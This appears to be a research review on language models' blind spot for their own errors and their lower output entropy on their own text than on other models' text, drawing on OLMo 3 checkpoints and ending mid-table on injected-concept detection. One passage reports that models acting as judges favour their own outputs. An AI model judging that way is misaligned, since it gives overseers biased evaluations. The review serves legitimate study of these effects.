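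A model's real mistakes are much harder for it to detect than planted ones. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and placed them in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Part of the difference arises because some of the problems were at olympiad level. But a model that made a mistake because it lacks the relevant knowledge will also usually fail to recognise the mistake when shown it again.

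### Corrections in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for assistants normally remove their mistakes before submitting, and raters prefer polished answers. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets Tsui examined, the median answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", and 95 per cent of answers contained at most one. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median answers contained 30 and 170 such words. Those answers are much longer, which explains some of the difference.

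Reinforcement learning can make such words common because the reward depends on the final result. If a sampled answer contains a wrong step, then "Wait" and the right step, it passes the check, and training makes the whole answer more likely, including "Wait".

The results for reasoning models fit this explanation. When the error was in its own turn, DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, reached the right answer 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3 to 90.2 per cent. Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 per cent with thinking turned off and 89.4 per cent with it on, using the same parameters. Reasoning models generally had small blind spots, and some were slightly negative, meaning that the model did better when the error was in its own answer.

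A model can get this benefit without training on its own samples. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples written by other models, and its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. On the one-step questions and school mathematics, part of the reduction came from lower accuracy on errors in the user's message, but accuracy on errors in the model's own answer also rose sharply, from 13.6 to 61.9 per cent on the one-step questions. Two Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning examples showed an average reduction of 84.1 per cent. All of this fine-tuning was teacher forcing on off-policy text, so supervised fine-tuning can pass on the habit of correcting errors, which reinforcement learning may have produced in the first place.

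Pretraining also provides some of this ability, since a base model can evidently correct mistakes before any post-training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested 40 partly or fully pretrained versions of OLMo 2 on six kinds of task. The researchers showed each version faulty reasoning followed by "Wait,". In 231 of the 240 combinations of version and task, the model openly corrected at least one planted error, and in 154 it corrected at least one of its own. One success per combination is a low bar, and the tests of the model's own errors used only questions that every version of that size had failed.

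It is less clear that fine-tuning examples need to contain real corrections. *First Try Matters* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on the same 6,000 problems, using different mixtures of reasoning that fixes a wrong answer and reasoning that only confirms a right one. The corrective examples were no more useful. Reflection in the training data helped mostly by improving the models' first answers. The study measured overall performance, not recovery from planted errors, so both results may be right. A model could learn from confirmatory examples to check what it has written, and that habit could lead it to correct a planted error.

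### Newer models

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports related tests on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A wrong answer appeared either as a suggestion in the user's message or in earlier assistant turns, and the user then asked the question again. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 39 per cent after the user's wrong suggestion and 37 per cent after the assistant's apparent mistakes. On programming problems, it fell by 45 and 36 per cent.

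In these tests, an error under the assistant's header did no more harm than one under the user's. The models and tasks differed from Tsui's, and so did the position of the error. Here the model started a new reply in both cases, whereas Tsui's model had to interrupt an answer it had already begun. This supports the idea that position accounts for much of the blind spot. On controversial questions, however, the models abandoned their usual view more often when an earlier assistant turn held the opposite one (28 per cent of replies) than when the user did (18 per cent).

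Nam and colleagues tested seven smaller open models on multiple-choice science questions. They chose the planted mistake at random from the wrong options, so it was often an answer the model would have been unlikely to give. After the planted answer had appeared ten times in the model's earlier turns, at least 75 per cent of each model's wrong answers repeated it, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three wrong options. If the models could tell that they hadn't written these answers, that didn't stop them from repeating the mistake.

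Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards helped only modestly and inconsistently. When the training prompts also contained planted mistakes, accuracy after mistakes in earlier assistant turns was 43 per cent higher than with ordinary training. One would expect this if ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no practice with text it didn't write. But the model could have learned to ignore all earlier answers, whoever wrote them. The improvement also didn't always help the model correct its own attempts over several turns.

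### Wrong or merely foreign

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach self-correction without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, a program replaced one to four steps with errors. The words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step followed each error. The loss covered those words and the correction but not the error.

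The models learned to flag planted errors. They were much worse at flagging errors made by a twin model, which started from the same network but trained only on correct solutions. The twin's errors are close to the model's own, though not strictly on-policy.

| Model and task | Flagged planted errors | Flagged the twin's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
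| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In multiplication, 95 to 99 per cent of the twin's errors appeared at least once when the program generated 10,000 errors for the same step, so the planted errors weren't simply of the wrong kind. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models didn't learn which errors they tend to make in a given context.

Alternatively, the models may have learned to detect steps they didn't write, rather than wrong steps. A model's own mistake is usually a token it considers likely. A wrong digit to which it gives a probability of 0.6 has a surprisal of 0.5 nats, while a randomly planted digit with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. A model that flagged surprising steps would catch most planted errors and miss most of its own. In that case, supervised fine-tuning would have produced implicit recognition.

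Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the model detects errors or foreign steps, because they didn't score false alarms. Sudoku would suit such a test because several moves are often correct, so an experimenter could plant a correct move that the model was unlikely to choose. The model should flag that move if it detects foreign steps, but not if it detects only errors.

In the same experiment, Qwen2.5 flagged 78 per cent of its twin's multiplication errors but corrected only 40 per cent. When it failed to correct an error, it often repeated the wrong step, sometimes straight after writing that it had made a mistake.

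A model can also get past an error without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models on school mathematics problems. In 55 to 78 per cent of cases, the final answer was right although the error remained in the reasoning. The models openly corrected the error in less than 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B openly recovered in 42.7 per cent of cases on the same problems and 81.9 per cent on harder ones. Counting phrases such as "Wait" would therefore miss most of the recoveries in the DeepSeek models. A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model noticed the error, since it may have solved the problem again from the question.

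Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the reasoning of nine open models on problems they could all solve. Some changes introduced wrong steps or invented facts. Others were harmless, such as a step by another model or a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far, and tested how models react to foreign text that is correct. The models usually recovered, especially the larger ones, and often used phrases of doubt such as "wait" as they did so. Early changes did more damage than late ones.

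After another model paraphrased all of its reasoning, the model expressed less doubt and its accuracy fell. If it distrusted foreign text, it should have expressed more doubt. It may have continued in the paraphrase's more polished style, since hesitant phrases in a prefix make further hesitation more likely. On this evidence, reasoning models adapt to foreign text in their own turn more than they resist it.

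Most of these experiments counted correct answers, but a model can reach the same answer after its own text and after text it didn't write while assigning quite different probabilities to tokens along the way. That difference would appear in the entropy of its predictions, even if the model never corrected a mistake.

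## Output entropy on a model's own text and on other models' text

G. and Lindsey compared the entropy of assistants' predictions on their own answers and on answers by other models.

### Five models and twenty prompts

The main experiment used 20 open-ended prompts, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What is the meaning of life?". Five instruction-tuned models answered them, and each model then processed its own answers and those of the other four. At every position in an answer, the model computed a distribution for the next token, and the experimenters averaged the entropy of those distributions.

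All five models had their lowest entropy on their own answers. If authorship made no difference, each model would have a one in five chance of this result, and the chance of all five showing it would be about one in 3,000. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap.

The design is reciprocal, since every model processed every other model's answers, and this removes two simple explanations. One model may write in stock phrases that any model can predict, and another may be confident about everything it processes. Let $H_A(b)$ be the entropy of model $A$ on the answers $b$ that model $B$ wrote, and so on. The average advantage of the two models on their own text is

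$$I=\tfrac12\big[H_A(b)-H_A(a)+H_B(a)-H_B(b)\big]$$

If entropy were the sum of one term for the reader and one for the text, the terms would cancel and $I$ would be zero. Suppose $A$ has an entropy of 0.10 nats on its own answers and 0.35 on $B$'s, while $B$ has 0.30 on its own and 0.50 on $A$'s. $B$ is less certain overall, but $I$ is 0.225 nats, and adding a nat to both of $B$'s figures would not change it. In the experiment, every model had its lowest entropy on its own text, so $I$ must be positive for every pair. The prompts were the same, so differences in subject can't explain the result.

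The base model's result also rules out the possibility that sampling alone makes a model's own text low in entropy. A model need not have lower entropy on its own text than on text from another source. It does give its own samples higher log probabilities, on average, than any other model gives them, but that compares two models on the same text. Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises when base models continue their own prose at length.

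So the result depends on the match between the model reading the text and the model that wrote it. The model may be recognizing its own writing, or it may simply be best at predicting its own habits.

### The size of the gap

G. and Lindsey write in summary that entropy is three to four times lower on-policy than off-policy, across model families and sizes. This description fits the experiments with the 20 shared prompts, the ones that varied family and size. Models with about 2 billion parameters showed no gap between the two entropies, so the factor can't apply to them. At 70 billion parameters, the gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats. For example, a model with an entropy of 0.10 nats on its own text and 0.35 on other models' text would fit both the factor and this gap.

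A ratio can also make a small difference look large when the smaller number is close to zero. Entropies of 0.02 and 0.08 nats differ by a factor of four, but in both cases the model is almost certain of the next token.

The difference is larger between chat output and web text. To produce natural conversations, G. and Lindsey extended the prompts to 30 topics and had a small Qwen model write the user's follow-up questions. The median entropy was 0.02 nats on chat output and 1.74 nats on web text, a factor of 87. If a model is choosing between two tokens, 0.02 nats means it gives one of them a probability of about 99.7 per cent. An entropy of 1.74 nats is equivalent to choosing among nearly six equally likely tokens.

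Most of that difference may come from genre and format rather than authorship. Web pages range from recipes to forum arguments, while an assistant's answers are usually orderly explanations. The web text also lacks the chat headers. The much smaller gap between answers to the same prompts is therefore better evidence about recognition.

The effect of model size is harder to explain. Larger models may be better at detecting their own style. But a larger model's answers might also be easy for a small model to predict because they are more coherent, which could offset any advantage the small model has on its own text. The reciprocal average $I$ would separate these two explanations if the larger model were also given the small model's answers.

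### The assistant's turn and its character

The drop in entropy occurs mainly in the assistant's turn. It is larger there when the model is processing its own earlier output, and larger under the default Assistant character than under other characters that a system prompt assigns. (A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You are a pirate".)

When a model plays a pirate, it samples the pirate's words from its own distribution, so they are just as on-policy as the Assistant's. A network that tracked only whether it had sampled its tokens should therefore respond equally to both, but output entropy drops less for other characters. This could mean that the model mainly recognizes the Assistant's way of writing. It could also mean that pirate talk is more varied, whether or not the model recognizes it.

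Other research finds that the Assistant has a special status among the characters a model can play. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares models' average internal states as they play different characters and finds that post-training steers a model towards one region of this "persona space", but only loosely ties it there. The essay *What would it mean if assistants are privileged* lists unusually concentrated token probabilities as one form this special status could take. This would be an alternative explanation to self-recognition, because a model could be more certain about any text that sounds like the Assistant, whoever wrote it.

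In an example from the same essay, Gemma 4 31B had to continue a user's message that began "I have a problem. I", and it repeated the word "own" over and over. It must have been nearly certain of each next token, so its entropy in the user's turn would have been very low, even though the text resembles neither a user's writing nor the Assistant's. Very low entropy can be a sign that a model has broken down.

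A small experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) measured how a network's surprisal on its own text changes when the prompt it wrote the text under is replaced. Playing a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question about looking at the stars. It then processed each answer twice, once under the original role prompt and once under "You are a helpful assistant". Average surprisal over the first 20 tokens was two to three times higher under the assistant prompt, but the difference had shrunk considerably by token 80.

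The network was the same in both conditions, so only the tokens' likelihood given the prompt changed. This agrees with the definition of on-policy tokens. The decline also shows that a model soon adapts to a style it didn't expect, so a long passage it didn't write would become less distinctive towards its end.

This comparison used only three answers, and their first tokens had a surprisal of 15 to 22 nats even under the matching prompt. G. attributes this to the uncertainty at the start of any answer, but a formatting mismatch there seems more likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so entropy can't exceed 11.8 nats, and the surprisal of a model's own first tokens shouldn't average 15. The mismatch would affect both conditions, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

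### How surprise raises entropy

G. and Lindsey traced part of the entropy gap to the surprisal of the most recent token. For a fixed context, they recorded the entropy $H$ of the model's next-token distribution. They then picked a token of a chosen rank from that distribution, noted its surprisal $S$, appended it to the context, and recorded the entropy $H'$ of the next distribution. They repeated this for 20 ranks in each context. In one example, the most probable token was "were", and less probable choices included "lived" and "built". Since the preceding context stayed the same, only the appended token could account for differences in $H'$.

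They ran the test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with 20 chat prompts, at the point where the answer begins, and on the same model with 50 passages of web text and no chat formatting. The base model processed web passages too. In each condition, a straight line fitted the results fairly well:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

The slope $a$ measures how strongly entropy responds to the relative excess surprisal on the right, and the intercept $\beta$ is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

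The slope was similar in all three conditions. The intercept was close to zero for web text in both the base and the instruction-tuned model, but strongly negative with chat formatting. So with chat formatting, entropy fell even after a token with ordinary surprisal.

In the sleeping cat example, the model's entropy is 0.80 nats. Let $a$ be 0.2, and let $\beta$ be 0 for web text and −0.3 for chat. These values are illustrative, not fitted. For "stove" in the chat format, the relative change is $0.2\times1.87-0.3=0.07$, so entropy rises by 7 per cent to 0.86 nats. The same calculation applies to the other cases.

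| Appended word | Probability | Relative excess surprisal | Next entropy, web text | Next entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roof | 0.70 | −0.56 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| floor | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| stove | 0.10 | 1.87 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| Average over the model's own samples | – | 0 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Excess surprisal averages zero on a model's own samples, so only the intercept is left in the last row. Entropy stays level on average in web text and falls by 30 per cent in chat. An editor who always inserts "stove" keeps the entropy high.

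But an editor who always inserts "roof" lowers the entropy to 0.47 nats, below the average for the model's own samples. The formula therefore gives the lowest entropy after the most predictable tokens, whether or not the model chose them. If surprise were the whole explanation, a model would have lower entropy on text made up of its most probable tokens than on its own samples.

Multiplying the formula by $H$ shows how this mechanism combines with the narrowing that post-training causes:

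$$H'-H\approx a\,(S-H)+\beta H$$

For a broad model with an entropy of 3 nats, a foreign word with a surprisal of 3 nats is ordinary and doesn't affect entropy through the first term. For a narrowed model with an entropy of 0.05 nats, the same surprisal exceeds the model's entropy by 2.95 nats. With the illustrative chat values, entropy would then rise from 0.05 to about 0.62 nats, if the straight line still holds that far out. A base model and an assistant could therefore be equally sensitive to surprise, but only the assistant would show a large gap between its own text and other text.

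An unexpected word suggests that a document is diverging from what a base model predicted, so the words after it are harder to predict as well. Pretraining therefore rewards the model for making less confident predictions after such a word, even though all the text comes from other writers.

The negative intercept reflects chat formatting, but it is harder to interpret because the chat measurements come from the start of an answer, while the others come from web passages. An answer's first word often settles which of several stock openings the model will use, making the next word easier to predict, and this could explain some of the intercept. The intercept also can't stay the same throughout an answer, because a fall of 30 per cent at each of ten tokens would leave only 3 per cent of the original entropy. Measuring entropy in the middle of the model's own answers and other models' answers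 would show whether the intercept depends on which model wrote the preceding text.

Training might favour such certainty because, as G. argues in the essay *Reinforcement learning agency and taste*, it limits the noise that random sampling adds over a long task. A model that gives its most likely token a probability of 99 per cent samples a different token about ten times in 1,000, compared with about once at 99.9 per cent.

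### Changing the internal signal

The fitted line shows that surprising tokens lead to higher entropy. To find which internal states produce this effect, G. and Lindsey looked for a representation of surprise in the network. They grouped its states by the surprisal of the incoming token and averaged each group. They then shifted the states in the first 40 of the network's 80 layers towards one group's average, without changing the text.

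Shifting towards the high-surprise groups raised output entropy, and shifting towards the low-surprise groups lowered it. The network therefore represents how unlikely the last token was, and this representation affects how certain its next prediction is.

The network also represents its own entropy, but this representation seems to have little effect on the output. When G. and Lindsey steered it across a range of 0.93 nats, output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats in web text.

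The network also stores this information in different directions depending on the text. For web text, the instruction-tuned model's directions were mostly similar to the base model's, with cosine similarities between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities tested (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). When the instruction-tuned model processed its own chat answers, all eight similarities with the base model were negative, between −0.06 and −0.38.

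This looks like a separate mode for the model's own text, but the model's own text was again in the chat format, while the foreign text came from web pages. Putting another model's answer in the assistant's turn would show whether the directions change with the writer or with the format. Without that test, the steering results are stronger evidence than this comparison, and they establish a response to surprise. G. and Lindsey say they don't know how the surprise signal changes entropy or what else contributes to the gap.

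### Recognition or familiarity

The results from the five models meet the broad definition of implicit recognition, because each model processed its own text differently from other models' text. The disagreement is about whether the models detect authorship or just find some text familiar, meaning that they give its tokens high probabilities.

Familiarity alone could produce the whole pattern. Post-training narrows each model towards particular habits, other models' answers depart from those habits more often, and each unexpected token raises entropy. None of this requires the model to represent the text as its own. The reciprocal design can't rule out this explanation, because each model is normally most familiar with its own habits.

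The higher entropy may be well calibrated. If a model infers from an answer's style that another system wrote it, the model should be less certain about the next word, because it has learned less about how that system writes. Comparing surprisal with entropy on other models' answers would test this. Equal averages would mean that the model has adjusted for the unfamiliar writer, whereas higher surprisal would mean that it is still predicting text like its own.

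Famous texts are a good test of whether low entropy indicates authorship, because a model can have memorized them without having written them. G. gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passages from texts such as Shakespeare's works and the Declaration of Independence. The model's output entropy was very low on these passages, but when asked, it almost never claimed to have written them. Using low entropy to identify the model's own text would therefore wrongly include them.

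Entropy is still somewhat related to whether a model says it wrote a text. In the same work, the model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare. The unmodified Assistant then judged whether it had written them. Across personas, the more the Assistant's entropy on the summaries exceeded the persona's own, the less often the Assistant claimed to have written them (correlation −0.81).

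That comparison controls for text that is easy to predict under any persona, but it still fails on memorized text. Entropy can't be negative, so if the Assistant's entropy on a passage is 0.02 nats, it can exceed another persona's entropy by at most 0.02 nats. A rule based on the difference would therefore predict that the Assistant claims to have written the Declaration of Independence. The model must be using something else to reject it, possibly knowledge of who the real author was. G. reports that Llama can identify famous writers from short extracts.

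The rule also failed when the model judged authorship while playing some other characters, such as a pirate, a dragon or Shakespeare. Comparing the judge's entropy with the writer's no longer predicted the answers, but comparing it with the Assistant's entropy on the same text worked better. G. tried 23 personas as the point of comparison, and the Assistant ranked in the top three for seven of the eight most distinctive judges. These judges seem to claim text as their own when they find it more predictable than the Assistant does. G. proposes that the network compares the active persona with the Assistant as the default alternative, but the evidence is correlational.

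G. tested this more directly by steering Llama's internal states along a direction associated with entropy while the model judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 written by people. Before steering, Llama gave an average probability of 0.85 to having written its own summaries and 0.16 to having written the human ones. Puzzlingly, strong steering towards low entropy at every position raised both averages to about 0.99, and strong steering towards high entropy lowered both to about 0.05.

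Most of the effect came from shifting the states at the tokens before the summary. A strong shift at the summary's own tokens, whether positive or negative, made the model say it had not written its own summaries, and never made it say it had written the human ones. If the model judged a summary by how uncertain it was while processing it, shifting the states at the summary's own tokens should have had the same effect as shifting the earlier ones. So the steering direction can change the model's answer without measuring the text being judged. It may affect how readily the model says it wrote any text, which would also explain why steering everywhere changed its answers for both kinds of summary together.

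Research on models as judges has a similar dispute about familiarity. Models often rate their own answers too highly. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested six models and found that all but one rated answers with lower perplexity more highly. This held whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, so the study attributed the bias to familiarity.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that familiarity may not fully explain why judges favour their own outputs. For each judge, the study sorted the outputs of 12 models into four groups by perplexity. Within the most familiar, lowest-perplexity group, the judges still favoured their own outputs, with a ratio of 1.48 on a programming benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark, where 1 would mean no favouritism. Familiarity could still contribute to the programming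 result, because the group contains a quarter of all outputs and the judges' own could have been the most familiar ones in it. The ratios also measure preference, which can differ from recognition.

The same approach would make the entropy experiment more informative. Researchers could select passages by other models that have the same average surprisal for the model being tested as its own text, place both in the assistant's turn and compare the output entropy that follows. If the gap disappeared, familiarity would be enough to explain it. If it remained, the model must be responding to something other than average surprisal, such as a pattern spread over many tokens.

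The two explanations also predict different effects of training. If entropy drops because a model has learned that it is acting, the gap should depend on training with the model's own samples. If narrowing and an existing sensitivity to surprise are enough to explain the drop, supervised fine-tuning on answers written by other models should already produce a gap.

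## Which training stage produces the difference: the OLMo 3 checkpoints

Researchers can test this on OLMo 3 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and a copy of the model saved at the end of each training stage. G. and Lindsey used these copies, called checkpoints, to find when the entropy gap first appears.

### Four checkpoints

This experiment used four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, taken after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each checkpoint answered the 20 open-ended questions, then processed its own answers and those of the five assistants from the main experiment. The answers appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or as plain text without chat headers. The table compares each checkpoint's entropy on its own answers with its average entropy on the other models' answers.

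| Checkpoint | Assistant's turn | User's turn | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | About equal | About equal | About equal |
| SFT | Lower on own | Higher on own | Higher on own |
| DPO | Lower on own | Lower on own | Lower on own |
| RLVR | Lower, gap slightly wider | Lower, gap wider | Lower, gap wider |

The result for the OLMo 3 base model is more informative than the earlier one for the Llama base model, because the OLMo 3 model processed text it generated itself. The Llama base model processed answers written by the instruction-tuned Llama.

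The gap appears after SFT, before OLMo 3 has trained on any of its own samples. G. and Lindsey conclude that the effect doesn't require on-policy training, a result they call surprising. RLVR, the only stage that uses the model's own samples, widens the gap modestly.

### Who wrote the training text

This conclusion holds only if the SFT and DPO data came from other writers. G. and Lindsey don't say whether they tested the Think or the Instruct version, but *Olmo 3* lists the data sources for both.

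QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote most of the SFT data for Think, which contained about 2.25 million examples. Instruct started from the Think SFT checkpoint and was then trained on about 2.15 million shorter examples. For this second set, GPT-4.1 wrote new answers to replace those by older OpenAI models, and several GPT models produced the tool-use examples.

The DPO stage for the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 200,000 pairs of answers by the two Qwen models. The DPO stage for Instruct also used pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of about 20 models. These models included three sizes of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, but not OLMo 3.

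So the text was off-policy at both stages, which means a model can develop the gap without training on its own samples. But QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had themselves been through reinforcement learning, and SFT on their answers can pass on the narrow habits they learned from it. The result therefore leaves open whether the gap would appear if none of the models that wrote the training text had trained on their own samples either.

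The base model had also been trained on a lot of model-written text. About 76 per cent of its main pretraining mix came from web pages collected up to December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, so some of them must have contained chatbot output. The developers chose pages using a classifier whose training examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. They repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times, which probably gave more weight to pages that read like an assistant's answers.

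A later phase used 100 billion tokens, about 57 per cent of them from sources that the developers label synthetic. Models such as Qwen3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote or rewrote much of this material. One exception is Flan, which makes up 5 per cent of the mix and consists largely of older datasets put into templates. The final phase, which taught the model to handle long documents, took about two-thirds of its tokens from the same mix. Altogether, the base model processed nearly 100 billion tokens from these synthetic sources, which made up less than 2 per cent of its training text and came at the end of training.

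Exposure to other assistants' writing therefore didn't produce a gap by itself. But the base model hadn't yet learned the special tokens that mark chat turns. The developers didn't introduce them until SFT because, in trials, models trained on them earlier kept inserting them in their answers, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0. The base model so far had no way to interpret the assistant's header, so it couldn't have had a gap that depended on it. The lack of a gap in plain text is better evidence, because the base model was already familiar with that format.

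### The proposed cascade

G. and Lindsey suggest that the gap grows through a cascade. Post-training first makes the model's predictions more confident during the assistant's turn, so more of the tokens it samples there have low surprisal. Base models already tend to make more certain predictions after unsurprising tokens. Each such token therefore narrows the next distribution, which makes the next token likely to be even less surprising. When the model reads another model's answer, tokens to which it gave low probability keep interrupting this process.

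An experiment with the Llama base model supports part of this. As the model continued web text, its entropy fell at a low temperature, rose at a high temperature, and stayed roughly level at a temperature of 1.

At a temperature of 1, excess surprisal averages zero on plain samples, so it doesn't explain why entropy would keep falling on the model's own text. A continued fall must come from something else, such as sampling at a lower temperature or the extra drop in entropy in chat format, though that drop may not continue beyond the beginning of an answer.

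A gap doesn't require a full cascade, though. If foreign tokens raise entropy and the model's own tokens leave it unchanged, the model will still be more certain on its own text. In a cascade, entropy on the model's own text should keep falling over the length of an answer, rather than staying level while entropy on foreign text rises. Averages over whole answers can't distinguish these two patterns.

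### Other features of the training

SFT simultaneously introduced the chat headers, replaced varied documents with a narrower set of answers, and began training only on the assistant's tokens. G. and Lindsey suggest that this last change could make the model especially confident in the assistant's turn, which fits the gap that SFT produced there. This explanation fits the DPO result less well, because the gap appeared in every format after DPO, which also trained only on the assistant's tokens.

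How developers select training data may also matter. OLMo 3's developers kept only the programming answers that passed tests, and they checked that answers to detailed instructions followed those instructions. Selection by outcome is usually associated with reinforcement learning, but OLMo 3's SFT already included it. Fine-tuning another copy on unselected answers from the same models would show whether selection contributes to the gap.

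DPO adds a contrast between two answers, which can make a whole way of writing less likely. In the GPT-judged part of the Instruct data, two of the four candidate answers to each prompt came from a group of seven smaller or older models, and the worst of the four became the rejected answer. That group included Yi-34B, and a later version, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, wrote some of the foreign answers in the entropy experiment. If G. and Lindsey tested the Instruct version, its DPO training may have made this kind of text more surprising in every format, without teaching the model anything about its own writing.

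### A changing reader and a changing text

A more basic problem with comparing stages is that G. and Lindsey changed both the network that processed the text and the text that counted as its own when they moved from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint. The gap could grow because the DPO network responds differently, or because its answers are easier for any model to predict.

The following invented entropies, in nats, show how the second explanation would work.

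| Checkpoint processing the text | SFT checkpoint's answers | DPO checkpoint's answers | Other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| DPO | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The SFT checkpoint has higher entropy on its own answers than on other models' answers, by 0.05 nats. The DPO checkpoint has lower entropy on its own, by 0.08 nats. This looks like the change that G. and Lindsey found outside the assistant's turn. But in the table, the DPO checkpoint's answers are simply easier to predict, by 0.13 nats for both networks. The reciprocal average $I$, which measures how much two models favour their own text, is

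$$I=\tfrac12\big[(0.27-0.40)+(0.38-0.25)\big]=0$$

If the SFT checkpoint's entropy on the DPO checkpoint's answers were 0.40 instead of 0.27, $I$ would be 0.065 nats, which would be evidence that each checkpoint has an advantage on its own text.

Unlike the experiment with five assistants, the comparison between stages wasn't reciprocal. There is some reason to suspect that the text changed between stages, since Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO made the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's answers considerably less varied. If G. and Lindsey used the Think version, its answers may also have included long reasoning traces, which the five comparison models don't normally write.

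RLVR started from a model that already had a gap in every format, so its modest effect doesn't show what RLVR would do alone. If entropy was already close to zero on the model's own text in the assistant's turn, RLVR had little room to lower it further. This could explain why the gap widened more in the other two formats.

RLVR was also short, taking 750 updates for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, compared with about 1,560 for DPO and at least 11,000 for SFT. But its learning rate, which scales each update, was almost 30 times that of DPO, so RLVR could change the network more than the number of updates suggests. The subject matter may be a bigger limitation than the length, because about 80 per cent of the RLVR prompts involved mathematics, programming or precise instructions, while the test used general questions such as how vaccines work.

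The result comes from one model family and 20 questions. The five-assistant experiment shows that other families also have the gap after post-training, but it does not show which training stage produced it.

### Crossed and reordered experiments

The simplest improvement, which needs no further training, would be to run all four checkpoints on answers by all four, in each format. $I$ would then separate changes in the network from changes in the text. Researchers could also add answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which wrote SFT data. None of the five comparison models did, so the SFT checkpoint may have been more certain on its own answers because they resembled the answers it was trained on. If it is equally certain on answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, the gap reflects a familiar style, not recognition of its own tokens.

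Researchers could also track internal states across the checkpoints. G. and Lindsey compared chat answers with web text, which differ in both authorship and format. They also ran a control that kept the format fixed, replacing the assistant's turns in an instruction-tuned model's conversations with answers by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions that represent surprisal and entropy differed between the two sets of conversations almost as much as between chat answers and web text. This is better evidence that the model processes its own text differently, although a 3-billion-parameter model's answers may also differ in quality and predictability. Repeating the control on the OLMo 3 checkpoints would show at which training stage the directions start to differ.

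The effect of longer reinforcement learning is also easy to test, because the developers continued the Think run from 750 to 2,300 updates and released the result as OLMo 3.1. If training a model on its own samples strengthens recognition, $I$ between the model and other assistants should be larger after the longer run.

Changing the order of the stages would help identify the cause. The developers have already trained the 7-billion-parameter RL-Zero models for up to 2,000 updates. If those models have a gap, reinforcement learning can produce one without SFT or DPO. The test should use the plain prompts from their training, because these models never learned the chat headers.

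The developers also ran RLVR for 1,000 updates on a 7-billion-parameter SFT model that had not gone through DPO. Separately, they compared using the same Qwen3-32B answers for more SFT with using them as the preferred answers in DPO. The average score on ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5 with SFT and rose to 72.9 with DPO. Measuring entropy in those two models would show whether the contrast with a rejected answer also affects the gap. But the gap grows with model size, so these tests would be less sensitive at 7 billion parameters than at 32 billion.

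None of these runs isolates the effect of training on the model's own samples. To test it, researchers could fine-tune two copies of one checkpoint on the same number of correct answers to the same questions. The first copy would train on its own samples, and the second on about equally predictable answers from a different model. A third copy would write new answers after every update and train on those, as in reinforcement learning. If the first and third copies ended up with a larger $I$ than the second at a similar overall entropy, that would be evidence that on-policy training contributes to recognition. A larger $I$ in the third copy than in the first would suggest that the feedback between a model's updates and its later text also matters.

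### Noticing an injected concept

DPO also produced a clear change in a different ability, noticing when an experimenter changes the model's internal states. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They computed a direction that represents a concept such as "bread" and added it to the model's internal states at one layer. They told the model that this would happen in half the trials and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" A model shows the ability only if it answers yes more often with an injection than without one.

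The base version of Gemma 3 27B answered yes in about 40 per cent of trials with an injection and 42 per cent of trials without one. The base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of trial. The DPO checkpoint was the first to distinguish them, with almost no false alarms.

To find out why, Macar and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint on 5,000 of the preference pairs in several ways. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

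| Further training | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
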